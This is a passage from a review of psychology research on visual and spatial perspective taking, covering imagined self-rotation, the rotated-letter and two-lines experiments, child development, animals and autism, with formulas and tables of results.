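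Samuel and colleagues concluded that people imagine being in the other position without imagining the journey there. The posture effects are compatible with this conclusion. Turning the body towards the other person would shorten an imagined journey, but it also brings the body closer to the orientation one has to imagine, so the two should conflict less even if nobody imagines a journey. The wall experiments also have a limitation. Participants had to judge how the digits looked as well as where they were, so the results may not carry over fully to simple left-right judgements.

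### Turning oneself or turning the objects

Walking a quarter of the way clockwise round a table gives you the same view as standing still while someone turns the table a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Mathematically, you could therefore work out another person's left and right by imagining either movement. Psychologists call the imagined turning of an object mental rotation. Kessler and Thomson found that mental rotation, like imagined self-rotation, takes longer at larger angles, but that changes in posture affect the two differently.

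Differences between people also suggest that these are separate abilities. In *A dissociation between object manipulation spatial ability and spatial orientation ability*, Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001) developed tests in which people look at a flat array of objects, imagine standing within it and indicate the direction of a target. Two experiments by Hegarty and Waller, in *A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities* (2004), supported the separation of this ability from mental rotation. *Perspective Taking/Spatial Orientation Test* (Hegarty, Kozhevnikov and Waller, 2022) provides the instructions for their version, which forbid people to turn the booklet. Someone who turned it could line up the drawing by hand and would not have to imagine a new viewpoint.

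Ability tests can show that being good at either mental rotation or perspective taking doesn't guarantee being good at the other, but they reveal little about how people do either. *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling* (Negen, 2025) compared the two processes more closely by using the same pictures for both. Each picture showed an object made of ten cubes, with a green square on one face and a red T on another, and a blue T floating to one side. In the perspective-taking task, participants imagined moving until they were square with the blue T. In the mental rotation task, they imagined the object turning until the red T faced the blue one. In both tasks, they had to decide whether they would still see the green square.

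Negen followed up a 2005 brain-imaging study by Maryjane Wraga and colleagues. In that study, performance fell steadily as people imagined larger turns of an object, but improved at a middle angle when they imagined moving themselves. Negen's first experiment, with 20 people, also found that the size of the turn affected the two tasks differently, but accuracy in the self-movement task was best at 60° rather than the 90° he had predicted. He therefore registered a new set of seven predictions before running a second experiment, in which he scored 50 people on speed and accuracy together.

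All seven predictions held. For imagined object rotation, performance fell from 30° to 60° and again from 60° to 90°. For imagined self-movement, it was better at 60° than at 30° or 90°. A weaker version of one process can't produce both patterns, because between 30° and 60° performance improved for self-movement but fell for object rotation.

The peak for self-movement is well supported, but the evidence for the steady fall in object rotation is weaker. Both drops were small and reached statistical significance only because Negen tested only for a change in the predicted direction. Average performance even rose again at 120°, though not reliably.

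The peak at 60° is also hard to reconcile with the steady slowing that Michelon and Zacks found, although the tasks differ. Negen's participants judged whether a face of an object would be visible, not whether an object was on someone's left. Negen proposes that people rotate an object in small steps but handle a new viewpoint by choosing a set of axes, much as they choose a "north" when navigating. If so, "self-rotation" may be a misleading name for at least some of what people do. Samuel and colleagues' results with the wall also suggest that people can reach an imagined viewpoint without passing through the positions in between.

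### Taking the perspective of an empty seat

People sometimes describe where things lie from another person's position without being told to. Tversky and Hard (2008) showed respondents photographs of two objects on a table and asked them to describe where one was in relation to the other. When the photograph showed a person behind the table looking at or reaching for an object, a good proportion of respondents described the scene from that person's side. A natural interpretation is that they were responding socially to someone who might act on the objects.

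In the first of five studies in *Take a Seat and Get Into Its Shoes!* (2020), François Quesque and colleagues replicated the effect of a person. To their surprise, an armchair in the person's place led even more participants to describe the scene from its side. The explanation above does not easily account for this result.

A significant proportion of participants took the seat's perspective even in two studies where it might not be possible to sit on it, so imagining someone in the armchair doesn't seem to fully explain the effect. The wording of the question may also invite an answer from the chair's side, because "left of the chair" ordinarily means the chair's own left. But wording can't fully explain the effect either, because it also appeared in studies where nobody mentioned the seat.

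These findings suggest that people can adopt another position without attributing a mind to whatever occupies it. This is consistent with the formula, which uses only a position and a direction. Similarly, Michelon and Zacks found that left-right judgements slowed as the angle grew even with their asterisk, which had no front. Quesque and colleagues question whether describing a scene from another's side is a social response at all, even when a person is there.

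The judgement may still be easier from a person's position than from an empty chair's. In *The influence of another's actions and presence on perspective taking*, Lukošiūnaitė, Kovács and Sebanz (2024) asked 80 people whether a cup was on the left or right of an empty chair, and compared them with 78 people who made the same judgement about a man sitting still. Responses were slower for the chair at every angle, and the gap was widest at the largest angles. Kessler and Thomson had found the same. Lukošiūnaitė and colleagues suggest that people can line up their own body with a human one, which helps most when the imagined turn is large. But different people judged the chair and the man, so the groups may have differed in speed anyway.

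People's beliefs about the thing whose viewpoint they take may also matter. In *The role of potential agents in making spatial perspective taking social* (2013), Clements-Stephens and colleagues placed seven coloured wooden triangles around a model of three buildings. Students saw a picture of the model and had to work out which triangle had that view. This is closer to judging how a scene looks than to judging left and right, but it also requires a change of viewpoint. The students' social skills were measured with a questionnaire, on which higher scores meant poorer skills. Students who saw plain triangles first could do the task, and their accuracy had no reliable relation to their social skills (r = 0.13). When the triangles had eyes, students with better social skills were more accurate (r = −0.46). The same was true in another group when the researchers called plain triangles "aliens"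 (r = −0.36).

So people can work out where things lie from the position of something without a mind, but they may approach the task differently when they think it could have one. It is unclear how, because the correlations with social skills also depended on what students had just seen. Results for wooden artist's figures correlated with social skills when the figures came first (r = −0.39), but not when they followed fashion dolls (r = 0.14).

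## Working out how something looks to another

A 6 lying flat on a table reads as a 9 to the person opposite. To work out how it looks from any seat, let φ be the angle from the direction you face to the direction the numeral's top points, measured anticlockwise. If the numeral is upright for you, its top points straight away from you and φ is 0°. Let θ be the angular disparity, measured anticlockwise from your facing direction to the other person's. The numeral's orientation for them is then

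φ′ = φ − θ

Adding or subtracting 360° makes no difference. The table shows the formula's results for two numerals, with the other person at each side of a square table.

| Where the other person sits | θ | A 6 that is upright for you (φ = 0°) | A 6 with its top to your left (φ = 90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your side | 0° | 6 | on its side |
| To your right | 90° | on its side | 6 |
| Opposite you | 180° | 9 | on its side |
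| To your left | 270° | on its side | 9 |

Many people know the rule "a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side". This rule describes a 180° rotation, so it works only when θ is 180°. It gives the wrong answer for a neighbour who sees your upright 6 lying on its side. It does not apply to the numeral in the last column, which is neither a 6 nor a 9 from your seat, although one neighbour reads it as a 6 and the other as a 9.

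Even for someone opposite, the rule can fail with more than one digit, because a half-turn also reverses the digits' order. The number 69 looks the same from both sides, but flipping each digit where it stands gives 96. *Visual perspective taking without visual perspective taking* (Samuel, Eacott and Cole, 2022) used this to test whether people rely on flipping. 74 people saw photographs of a woman looking at a number that was upside down for her. Each photograph disappeared after three seconds, and participants then had to type the number she saw. When it was a 6, only 42 correctly typed 9. When it was 69, nine (12%) typed 96, a number neither they nor the woman had seen. In two further experiments, 19% and 21% made this error.

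These participants had apparently flipped the digits without considering the woman's view. Others may also have ignored her view without being detected, because doing so can also give the correct answer, 69. But when the photograph stayed on the screen, only one of 74 people typed 96, and 84% read the single digit correctly. People therefore seem to use flipping as a shortcut mainly when they have to work from memory.

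### What a change of orientation leaves out

The formula gives two people the same view if they stand in the same place and face the same way. But one of them may have poor eyesight or be looking through a blue filter, as in the earlier examples of Level 2, or through binoculars that make everything look larger. A change of reference frame can't account for these differences.

Apparent size also depends on distance, and changing the frame doesn't give apparent size either, because it leaves every length the same. Finding it requires the angle between the lines of sight from the person's eye to the two ends of the object. Suppose two lines, each a metre long, run along a wall with a metre between them. Someone stands two metres from the wall, level with the outer end of one line. That line takes up about 27° of their view and the other about 11°, so the nearer line looks more than twice as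 long, although the two are equal in every frame.

### Copying a view or reasoning about it

Ward, Ganis and Bach (2019) argued in *Spontaneous vicarious perception of the content of another's visual perspective* that people can do something close to seeing what another person sees. In their account, called perceptual simulation, an observer "paints" a mental image of the other person's view onto their own perceptual system. The processes that normally recognise objects can then work on this image as if it came from the observer's own eyes. If the image were accurate enough, the observer could use it to answer any question about how something looks to the other person.

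Steven Samuel, Geoff Cole and Madeline Eacott think that people mostly work out how something looks to someone else by reasoning from rules and everyday beliefs about vision that are often wrong. In one such mistake, the "Venus effect", people see a woman's face in a mirror in a picture and assume that she sees her own face too, although from her position the mirror would show her something else. About three-quarters of adults make this mistake.

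Cole, Samuel and Eacott (2022), in *A return of mental imagery*, suggest that people store a scene as propositions, abstract statements of relations such as "the chair is to the left of the desk". People can then use these propositions and distinctive landmarks to work out how the scene would be arranged from another viewpoint. The researchers allow that a mental image might accompany this reasoning, but the observer would have built the image from what they already knew, so inspecting it could not tell them anything new. Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn had a similar debate about mental imagery in general from the 1970s onwards.

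### Letters that face someone else

The main evidence for perceptual simulation comes from a task with rotated letters and digits. In Ward and colleagues' first experiment, 34 people saw a character appear on a table in one of eight orientations and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed (R or Я). People usually take longer the further a character is from upright, because they use mental rotation to judge it. On half the trials, another person sat at the left or right of the table. Participants were not told to consider this person, but they recognised characters faster when the characters were closer to upright from that person's position.

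Ward and colleagues modelled the recognition times with two angles, the character's distance from upright for the participant and for the other person. Written with the symbols above, the average result was

time = constant + 1.06|φ| + 0.41|φ′|

with times in milliseconds and each angle taken the shorter way round, so that it never exceeds 180°. Consider an R with its top to your right. It is 90° from upright for you, upright for someone on your left and upside down for someone on your right. The model predicts that you will recognise it about 74 milliseconds faster (0.41 × 180) when the person is on your left.

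An R that is mirror-reversed from one seat is mirror-reversed from every other, so the participant and the other person never disagree about the correct answer. This is an advantage over tasks with a 6 and a 9, where participants might slow down just because they know someone else would answer differently. Compared with trials on which nobody else was there, the other person's presence made some characters easier to recognise and others harder. The improvement matters because interference alone would not show that participants had gained anything from the other's view.

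A replication with 33 people gave almost the same result. In another experiment, half of the 54 participants saw a lamp in place of the person. The lamp pointed at the characters as the person did, but the characters' angle to the lamp had no reliable effect (0.08 milliseconds per degree, against 0.31 for the person). In a further experiment, half of the 52 participants were told to take the person's perspective, which roughly doubled the effect of the person's angle, from 0.40 to 0.84 milliseconds per degree.

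### The effect of where the person looks

If participants were copying what the other person saw, it should matter whether that person was looking at the character. Ward, Ganis and colleagues tested this with 32 participants in *Perspective taking as virtual navigation?* (2020). The other person looked either at the character or towards a corner of the room. That person's location affected recognition in both cases, and the data were almost five times more likely if gaze made no difference to this effect than if it did.

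A second experiment, with 80 people, assigned each participant to one kind of gaze and added a group in which the person looked out at the participant. The effect of location appeared in all three groups. This time the evidence that gaze made no difference was weak, because the data were less than twice as likely if it made no difference as if it did. In an unplanned analysis, longer exposure strengthened the effect when the person looked at the character and weakened it when the person looked at the participant. Ward and colleagues advise caution about this pattern, which did not appear in the first experiment.

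The researchers concluded that people work out what they could see from the other person's place, whether or not that person is looking. They compared this to the way people imagine themselves elsewhere when finding their way. This differs considerably from the idea that people see through another's eyes. It also leaves open whether the effect would persist if a barrier or opaque glasses blocked the other person's view.

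Gaze does seem to matter in a different task. In six studies for *In Search of Triggering Conditions for Spontaneous Visual Perspective Taking*, people saw a number that was a 9 from their own side and a 6 from another person's. They were most likely to read it as a 6 when the other person reached for an object, less likely when the person only looked at one, and less likely still when the person was merely present. These studies measured which reading people gave, while the letter task measured how quickly they recognised a character. Gaze might therefore affect which of two views people choose without affecting whether they work out both.

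In *Perspective-Taking*, Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020) draw a different conclusion from effects that persist when someone looks away. A woman sitting at a table presumably saw the number on it as she sat down, so participants may be responding to what she knows. They also note that an empty chair can make a number as ambiguous as a person does, and nobody would claim to have taken the chair's visual perspective. The chair is less of a problem for Ward and colleagues' revised account, because a chair marks a place from which someone could read the number. A lamp does not, which might explain why it had so little effect.

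### Other explanations of the letter effect

Participants in the letter task sometimes tilted their heads, which might have given them a better view of the character. Ward, Ganis and colleagues (2022), in *Is implicit Level-2 visual perspective-taking embodied?*, tested 61 people with and without a chin rest. The effect was the same in both conditions, so it does not depend on actual head movements. People may still use imagined self-rotation. In *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, judging how a numeral looked to someone else became harder as the angle between the two viewpoints grew, and also depended on the position of the participant's own body.

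*Visual perspective-taking and image-like representations* (Samuel, Hagspiel and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler explanation. Participants can turn a character upright either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the other person might influence which way they turn it. We expect people to sit where they can read what is in front of them. So when someone is on the left, participants might turn the character anticlockwise, as they would have to if it were upright for that person. They would then recognise characters that are upright for that person faster, without working out how the characters look to them. A lamp would not have the same influence, because nobody expects letters to face a lamp.

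Ward and colleagues had considered a bias of this kind. They argued that telling participants to take the other person's perspective should strengthen the effect only if the task measures perspective taking. The instruction did strengthen the effect, but it might also have made participants more inclined to mentally rotate characters from the other person's side.

The size of the effect at each angle is more informative. If participants always turned the character in the direction the person suggested, turning it the wrong way would add the most time for characters close to upright. A character 45° from upright would have to turn 315°, while one at 90° would have to turn 270°. In Ward and colleagues' model, which described the recognition times well, the person's location matters most at 90°. This is evidence against participants always following the person's suggestion, but they might follow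 it on only some trials, which would be harder to distinguish from perspective taking.

### Two lines on a wall

Samuel and colleagues wanted a test that people couldn't pass by mentally rotating a familiar symbol. They showed participants a photograph of someone looking at two equal lines on a wall and standing nearer to one of them. Participants then set two sliders to show how long each line looked to that person. The nearer line would be longer in an accurate image of the person's view. The study included eleven experiments, with about 60 people in each condition. The table gives the main results; the remaining participants set the lines equal.

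| What participants judged | Nearer line longer | Further line longer |
|---|---|---|
| The man's view (experiment 1) | 47% | 47% |
| The man's view, with both sliders on one screen (2) | 25% | 23% |
| Their own view if they stood in his place (4) | 48% | 45% |
| The photo a woman was taking with her phone (8) | 51% | 39% |
| The photo a camera on a tripod would take (9) | 46% | 34% |
| The man's view, with the picture still visible and no time limit (11) | 53% | 42% |
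| A photo from the woman's position, which they could see (6) | 82% | 18% |
| The same photo, with new participants (7) | 86% | 14% |

Whenever participants had to imagine the view, the lengths they gave the two lines did not reliably differ. They did much better when they could see the view, so difficulty using the sliders does not explain the result. Samuel and colleagues suggest that some people believed vision compensates for distance by stretching whatever is further away. They accept that a minority may have formed an accurate image, but doubt that most people judge appearance this way.

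One possible defence of perceptual simulation is that people simulate vision as it is after the brain has corrected for distance. We usually see a distant person as far away, not as tiny, and the man may likewise have seen two equal lines. Samuel and colleagues reply that participants should then have set the lines equal, which only a minority did. This is true of most of the experiments, but in the second, 52% set them equal. From the third experiment onwards, the instructions stressed that the lines' apparent lengths might differ from their real ones, which may have led people to look for a difference without knowing its direction.

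The results with cameras are a better reply, because a camera doesn't correct for distance and participants did no better with one. However, people also find it hard to judge the uncorrected sizes in their own view. In a version of the task described by Cole and colleagues, participants stood in the relevant position themselves and still misjudged the lines. In another study, people overestimated the size of an object's image on a mirror or window by about 60%. Cole and colleagues conclude that people who can't inspect a flat image of their own view are unlikely to manage it with someone else's.

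The same findings also weaken the two-lines experiments as a test of perceptual simulation. If people standing in the man's place misjudge the lines, someone who perfectly simulated his experience might misjudge them too. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people do not form a photograph-like copy of his view, but weaker evidence that they do not form a copy of what he experiences. Samuel and colleagues would not call a copy of his experience an image, because it does not preserve the sizes in the view.

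Drawings provide some further evidence against detailed copies. In 1989, Irvin Rock and colleagues asked people to draw a bent wire frame as it would look from 90° to the side. Independent judges could not match the drawings to the correct view, and a second experiment ruled out poor drawing skill as the reason.

### Colours through a filter

Cole and colleagues (2020) ask readers to imagine a man looking through a red filter. Readers can easily say that the scene looks red to him. The paper then adds a blue filter that overlaps the red one, and says that most people can't work out what colour he sees. This is a thought experiment, but it illustrates how people could be applying "red filter, red scene" as a piece of knowledge, without picturing anything.

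Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) measured judgements of colour in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*. Participants watched discs, ranging from yellow to green, pass under a blue filter, then picked the filtered colour from a scale of 24 tiles. In the first experiment, with 38 people, the filtered disc was always visible. It made no difference whether participants reported what they had seen themselves or what the experimenter opposite had seen.

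In the second experiment, a barrier hid the filtered disc from participants on half the trials, so they had to work out how it looked through the filter. The 22 people who did this alone chose colours an average of 16 pixels, or one tile, closer to the disc's true colour than when they could see it filtered. Another 23 people had to say what colour a second participant saw through the filter, and they showed no reliable bias towards the true colour.

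This result is hard to explain if people simply apply rules, since both groups had the same information and thinking about another viewer seems to have helped. But it doesn't show that people pictured the other's view, because all of them had watched every disc pass under the filter beforehand and could have remembered the colours. Samuel and colleagues also suggest that people may just have more practice at thinking about what others see than about what filters do.

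### How much of the view people copy

The dispute depends partly on how literally one takes "image". When Cole and colleagues criticise the idea of a picture in the head, other researchers sometimes object that nobody believes in it literally. Cole and colleagues reply that they can only assess what people have written, and that "painting" a mental image suggests a faithful copy. Ward and colleagues (2020) make the weaker claim that people simulate "relevant aspects" of another's view, and don't say how complete the simulation is. The two-lines experiments don't refute this version, because apparent length may be one of the aspects people leave out.

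The letter experiments don't require a detailed image either. They varied only the character's orientation, and φ′ can be found by changing the reference frame, without copying the colours, sizes or shading the other person sees. *Mentalizing Another's Visual World* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used moving patterns instead. After following instructions to take an avatar's view of the motion, participants were better at judging motion from their own view. This suggests that taking another's view can affect later perception, but the finding again concerns only one feature of a scene.

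The two sides now disagree less about orientation than their arguments about images suggest. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2026) asked participants to tell a 6 from a 9 as an avatar at another side of the screen would see them. They describe this as virtually aligning one's own body with the avatar's. After practice, participants found it as easy to press the button that matched the digit's location from the avatar's side as from their own.

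## Whether people have two capacities or one

Seeing a jar and having it on one's left are different relations, but people may use the same process to judge both for a partner. Someone who imagines sitting in the partner's chair can work out from there that a screen hides one jar and that another is on the left. People can also use different processes to judge the same relation. For example, one person may find a partner's left by imagining turning around, while another swaps left and right.

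Whether visual and spatial perspective taking are two capacities or one depends on the processes people use, so definitions can't settle it. Psychologists look for factors that affect one judgement but not the other, such as the angle between two viewpoints, a child's age or a developmental condition. They have found several such differences, but many of them separate Level 1 from Level 2, or perspective taking in general from reasoning about beliefs and feelings. Those findings don't show that visual and spatial perspective taking are separate.

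### Crossing content with level

Michelon and Zacks found that left-right judgements slowed steadily as the angular disparity grew, while visibility judgements did not. But their visibility task was visual and Level 1, and their left-right task was spatial and Level 2, so either difference could explain the result. Surtees and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations of content (visual or spatial) and level in 2013. Response times should rise with angle for both spatial judgements if content determines whether people use mental rotation, and for both Level 2 judgements if level does.

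| Judgement | Rise expected if content decides | Rise expected if level decides | Steady rise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he see it? (visual, Level 1) | no | no | no |
| Is it in front of him or behind him? (spatial, Level 1) | yes | no | no |
| Which number does he see? (visual, Level 2) | no | yes | yes |
| Is it on his left or right? (spatial, Level 2) | yes | yes | yes |

In the first experiment, 64 students in Belgium saw pictures of an avatar sitting in a room near a cube with a numeral on it. The avatar faced the same way as the student or was turned 60°, 120° or 180° away, and the cube was either near him or twice as far away. Each student made only one of the four types of judgement. A cue came first, such as a number or the French for "seen" or "behind", and the student pressed a button to say whether it matched the picture. The visibility and front-behind groups saw the same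 pictures. For left-right judgements, the cube had to stand to one side, at 45° from the direction the avatar faced.

Response times rose steadily with angle for both Level 2 judgements, but angle had no reliable effect on either Level 1 judgement. The effect of angle depended on level (p < 0.001) but not reliably on content (p = 0.314).

The cues raised two concerns. Students who read "six" might have pictured a 6 and compared it with the numeral on the cube, and "not seen" might have forced some of them to work through a double negative. In a second experiment, 32 new students answered without a cue by pressing one of two keys. Each student made either visual or spatial judgements, at both levels. Response times for Level 2 again rose steadily with angle. Those for Level 1 also varied with angle this time, but not steadily, and students did best at 60° and 120°. Whether the judgements were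 visual or spatial again made no reliable difference to the effect of angle (p = 0.121).

Overall speed did depend on whether the judgment was visual or spatial. In both experiments, students were faster to judge whether the cube was in front of the avatar than whether he could see it. At Level 2 the order was reversed, and they were faster to read the numeral from his side than to tell his left from his right.

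Surtees and colleagues explain the Level 2 difference by proposing that people imagine themselves in the avatar's position and then make the judgement as if it were their own. Most adults read a number more easily than they tell left from right, so reading the number would be easier from the avatar's position too. The Level 1 difference surprised the researchers. It may have arisen because the pictures showed the direction of the avatar's body more clearly than the direction of his eyes.

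Their account of Level 2 can be written as a sum. Let s(θ) be the time it takes to adopt a viewpoint at angle θ, and j the time it takes to make the judgement from there. Then

left-right time = s(θ) + j₁

numeral time = s(θ) + j₂

If the first step is the same for both, the two times differ by j₁ − j₂ at every angle, so the two curves are parallel. The 2013 results are compatible with this, because content changed the overall speed without reliably changing the effect of angle.

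But these results are weaker evidence for shared processes than they appear. At Level 1, nothing stood between the avatar and the cube, and his head and body faced the same way, so he could see the cube whenever it was in front of him. As Surtees and colleagues acknowledge, students could have answered whether he saw the cube by judging only whether it was in front of him.

The Level 2 results have another possible explanation. A 4 that is upright for the avatar is tilted by θ for the participant, so participants might have mentally turned the numeral upright, as people do with any tilted character, without imagining themselves in another position. Response times would rise with angle in that case too.

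### Turning the participant's body

Surtees, Apperly and Samson addressed this second problem in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*. They used Kessler and Thomson's posture method and had participants turn their bodies 60° to the left or right before each trial. The avatar was turned in the same direction as the participant on some trials and in the opposite direction on others.

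In the first experiment, 40 students checked cues against pictures, half of them judging left and right and half judging numerals. Posture had no reliable effect, though left-right judgements showed a trend. In the second experiment, 32 students chose their answers directly, with the avatar at 120° or 150°. Students made both judgements faster when their bodies were turned the same way as the avatar, and the effect was larger for left-right judgements.

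This makes it less likely that students were only turning the numeral mentally, because Kessler and Thomson had found that posture affects imagined self-rotation and object rotation differently. The two Level 2 judgements therefore seem able to share a process. The first experiment may have shown no effect because its cues let students compare the numeral with one they had already pictured, or because it was not sensitive enough to detect the effect.

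However, in both experiments in this study, angle affected left-right and numeral judgements differently (p = 0.004 and p = 0.001), contrary to the earlier study's finding. In the first experiment, left-right judgements slowed most between 60° and 120°, while numeral judgements slowed most between 120° and 180°. In the second, moving the avatar from 120° to 150° slowed left-right judgements but had no reliable effect on numeral judgements.

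People could still imagine turning for both judgements, but do so less often for numerals. Surtees and colleagues suggest that people vary their strategy more when judging numerals. Some might use a rule such as "if he faces me, he sees a different number", which takes no longer at larger angles. If people imagine turning on only some trials, average times will rise less steeply with angle.

In Ward and colleagues' letter experiments, however, restraining people's heads did not weaken the influence of another person's viewpoint. Ward and colleagues suggest that people shift their posture during such tasks because they are imagining moving to the other viewpoint, and that the shift does not help them imagine it. This explains why restraint does no harm, but it doesn't so easily explain why people answer faster when an experimenter has already turned them the right way. Participants in the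 basic letter task were not asked to consider the other person's view, though, and people may rely on their bodies more when they take a view deliberately.

The division between levels may also be less fundamental than the 2013 results suggest, at least for spatial judgements. In an experiment that Loy and Demberg describe, Muto and colleagues varied which sides of a reference object looked alike. People tended to imagine turning themselves when the two sides they had to tell apart looked alike, but not when they looked different. A person's left and right sides look alike, so this fits Kessler and Rutherford's explanation of why front and behind are easier. On this account, judging what is in front of an object with identical front and back should also require an imagined turn, although it counts as Level 1.

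### The order in which children learn

Children learn to make some of the four judgements earlier than others. Masangkay, Flavell and colleagues showed three-year-olds a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. Children who saw the cat could say that the adult opposite saw the dog. But when a picture of a turtle lay flat on the table, they could not say that it looked upside down to the adult. Moll and Tomasello later found that 24-month-olds could judge what another person sees.

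| Judgement | Age at which children make it consistently |
|---|---|
| Whether another sees a thing | about 2 |
| Whether it is in front of or behind them | 3 to 4 |
| How it looks to them | about 4 to 5 |
| Whether it is on their left or right | much later |

Children can tell whether another person sees a dog before they can tell that the person sees a turtle upside down. This gap is good evidence for separating the levels of visual perspective taking. It doesn't independently support applying the same levels to spatial judgements, because Surtees and colleagues based their spatial levels on the ages at which children learn the relevant spatial words.

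The table also suggests a division between visual and spatial judgements, since children succeed at the visual one earlier at each level. But the spatial ages come from studies of how children use "in front", "behind", "left" and "right". A child who doesn't know their own left hand from their right will fail to find someone else's left, however well they can imagine that person's position. The late age for left and right may therefore reflect difficulty with the words, and adults' slower left-right judgements suggest that some of this difficulty lasts into adulthood.

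Children begin to make Level 2 visual judgements at about the age when they pass false-belief tests. In one such test, a boy leaves his chocolate in one place, someone moves it while he is away, and the child has to say where he will look. Hamilton and colleagues found that scores on theory-of-mind tests, including false belief, predicted Level 2 visual judgements in children aged 4 to 8, whereas mental rotation scores did not. Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, suggest that this is because both tasks require a child to understand that two people can have conflicting views of the same thing, and to switch between them. Hamilton's finding links one kind of perspective taking to social reasoning, but the study did not include left-right judgements, so we can't tell from it whether they share that link.

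### What other animals manage

Bräuer, Call and Tomasello found that chimpanzees can tell whether a dominant rival sees a piece of food, which helps them know when it is safe to take it. Researchers have reported similar Level 1 abilities in other primates, dogs, goats and some birds. In a 2013 review of this work, Surtees and colleagues found no evidence that any non-human animal judged how a thing looks to another individual.

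This fits a division between the levels, but failing to find an ability is weak evidence that animals lack it, especially when they can't tell us whether another viewer sees a 6 or a 9. The studies also don't address the spatial half of the question. A goat that responds to where another goat is facing might be judging what the other goat sees or only what is in front of it, and the experiments did not test whether animals can judge another's left and right.

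### Whether the same people are good at both

If two tasks use the same process, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Brucato, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Spatial Perspective Taking*, compared four tests and found that the tests shared one common dimension, although each also measured something of its own. Test scores were also related to mental rotation.

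In *Spatial Perspective Taking is Distinct from Cognitive and Affective Perspective Taking*, Brucato, Newcombe and Chein then asked whether this ability is related to understanding what others believe or feel. Newcombe's curriculum vitae (2026) lists the paper as in press at the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Young adults took tests of all three abilities and of attentional control. Their spatial scores had little or no relation to either kind of social score or to attentional control. Brucato, Newcombe and Chein conclude that spatial perspective taking is a distinct ability.

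The paper defines spatial perspective taking as understanding what others *see*, which includes much of what other researchers call visual perspective taking. Despite its title, it therefore does not separate the two abilities. It does support a distinction between perspective taking as a whole and reasoning about beliefs and feelings.

Even that boundary is uncertain, because social tests meant to measure the same ability, whether understanding beliefs or understanding feelings, did not correlate with one another. The spatial tests correlated much better. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, also found that 207 adults' scores on different theory-of-mind tests were mostly very weakly related.

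Unreliable tests hide real correlations. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test measures without error. Suppose the true correlation between two abilities is 0.5, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The observed correlation will be only about 0.24. A weak correlation between a good spatial test and a poor social one is therefore compatible with a fairly strong relation between the abilities.

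If taking someone's viewpoint uses the same process as working out their feelings, doing one might help with the other. In three preregistered experiments reported in *Visuospatial and affective perspective-taking*, taking another's viewpoint did not improve people's recognition of emotions. *Altercentrism and a change in perspective on the self*, however, argues that psychological perspective taking grows out of visuospatial perspective taking. It cites an experiment in which imagining themselves in another person's position made participants feel more similar to that person and share more of that person's thoughts, but it acknowledges that almost all the other evidence for this view is correlational.

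People may also be able to describe a scene from another's side but rarely choose to do so. Loy and Demberg had listeners follow ambiguous requests such as "give me the potato on the right", which could refer to the listener's right or the speaker's. Listeners' choices were related to their spatial orientation ability but not to their social preferences or their ability to suppress a habitual response. By contrast, Stagnitto, Chierchia and Lecce (2026) found in *Do You See What I See (DYSWIS)* that people's tendency to take another's spatial perspective without being asked was unrelated to mental rotation or nonverbal reasoning. They suggest that this tendency may partly be a matter of choice.

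None of these correlations compares visual with spatial judgements, but an older experiment comes closer. Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2022) describe it in *It's Not You, It's Me*. Langdon and Coltheart showed 40 adults four coloured blocks on a stand and asked them to imagine either themselves or the stand turning. Some questions were about location, such as which block would be at the front and right. Others were about appearance and asked whether a picture matched the new view.

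Langdon and Coltheart divided participants by their scores for schizotypy, a set of personality traits related to schizophrenia. The two groups performed similarly on location questions. On appearance questions, participants with higher scores were slower when they had to imagine themselves turning, but faster when they had to imagine the stand turning.

Here a difference between people affected judgements of appearance but not of location, although both seem to require the same imagined turn. This is some evidence for separating visual from spatial judgements at Level 2. However, the groups were small, and the form of the questions also limits the evidence, because checking a whole picture requires keeping track of more blocks than naming a single block does. Participants also imagined their own view from a new place rather than another person's view.

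### Autism

Autistic people often have difficulty with tests of theory of mind, so researchers have studied them to learn whether perspective taking depends on the same abilities. Pearson, Ropar and Hamilton (2013) examined 13 studies in *A review of visual perspective taking in autism spectrum disorder*. Two of seven Level 1 studies found a difference between autistic and typical participants, as did two of three Level 2 studies. They concluded that Level 1 perspective taking may be intact in autism and Level 2 impaired.

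The second half of this conclusion rests on only three studies. In one of them, Tan and Harris asked which of two objects a doll would say was "in front". Pearson and colleagues counted this as Level 2 visual perspective taking, but the question is about location. They excluded two other studies for testing left and right. Sorting the studies by content (visual or spatial) as well as by level gives a different result.

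| Judgement | Studies | Studies in which autistic participants did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Whether another sees a thing | 7 | 2 |
| How a thing looks to another | 2 | 2 |
| Which object is in front for another | 1 | 0 |
| Which object is on the left or right | 2 | 0, though one found a difference in errors |
| Mixed, with no comparison group | 1 | not tested |

When the studies are sorted this way, autistic participants had trouble judging how things look to another person but little trouble judging where things lie relative to that person, as we would expect if the two Level 2 judgements relied on different abilities. But the studies of appearance tested children, while the left-right studies tested adults with an average age of about 37, who may have found ways around a difficulty that children still have. Nearly all the children in Tan and Harris's study succeeded, whether or not they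 were autistic, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

The Level 1 results are also less reassuring than the count suggests. In a study by Leekam and colleagues, autistic children scored about 67% and typical children 100%, but with only 12 children in each group the difference was not statistically reliable, so the study counts as one of the five that found no difference. The review is also inconsistent about one of the two studies counted as finding a difference, a hiding game by Reed. Its table lists worse performance in autistic children, but its text says the study replicated an earlier finding of similar performance.

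The most informative study is by Hamilton and colleagues, who compared two tasks with nearly the same geometry. Children saw a toy on a turntable before the experimenter covered it with a pot. In one task, the experimenter placed a doll at another side of the table, and the children picked the picture of what the doll would see when the pot came off. In the other, the experimenter turned the covered toy, and the children picked the picture of what they themselves would see. The 23 autistic children did worse than typical children at the doll task but better at the turning task.

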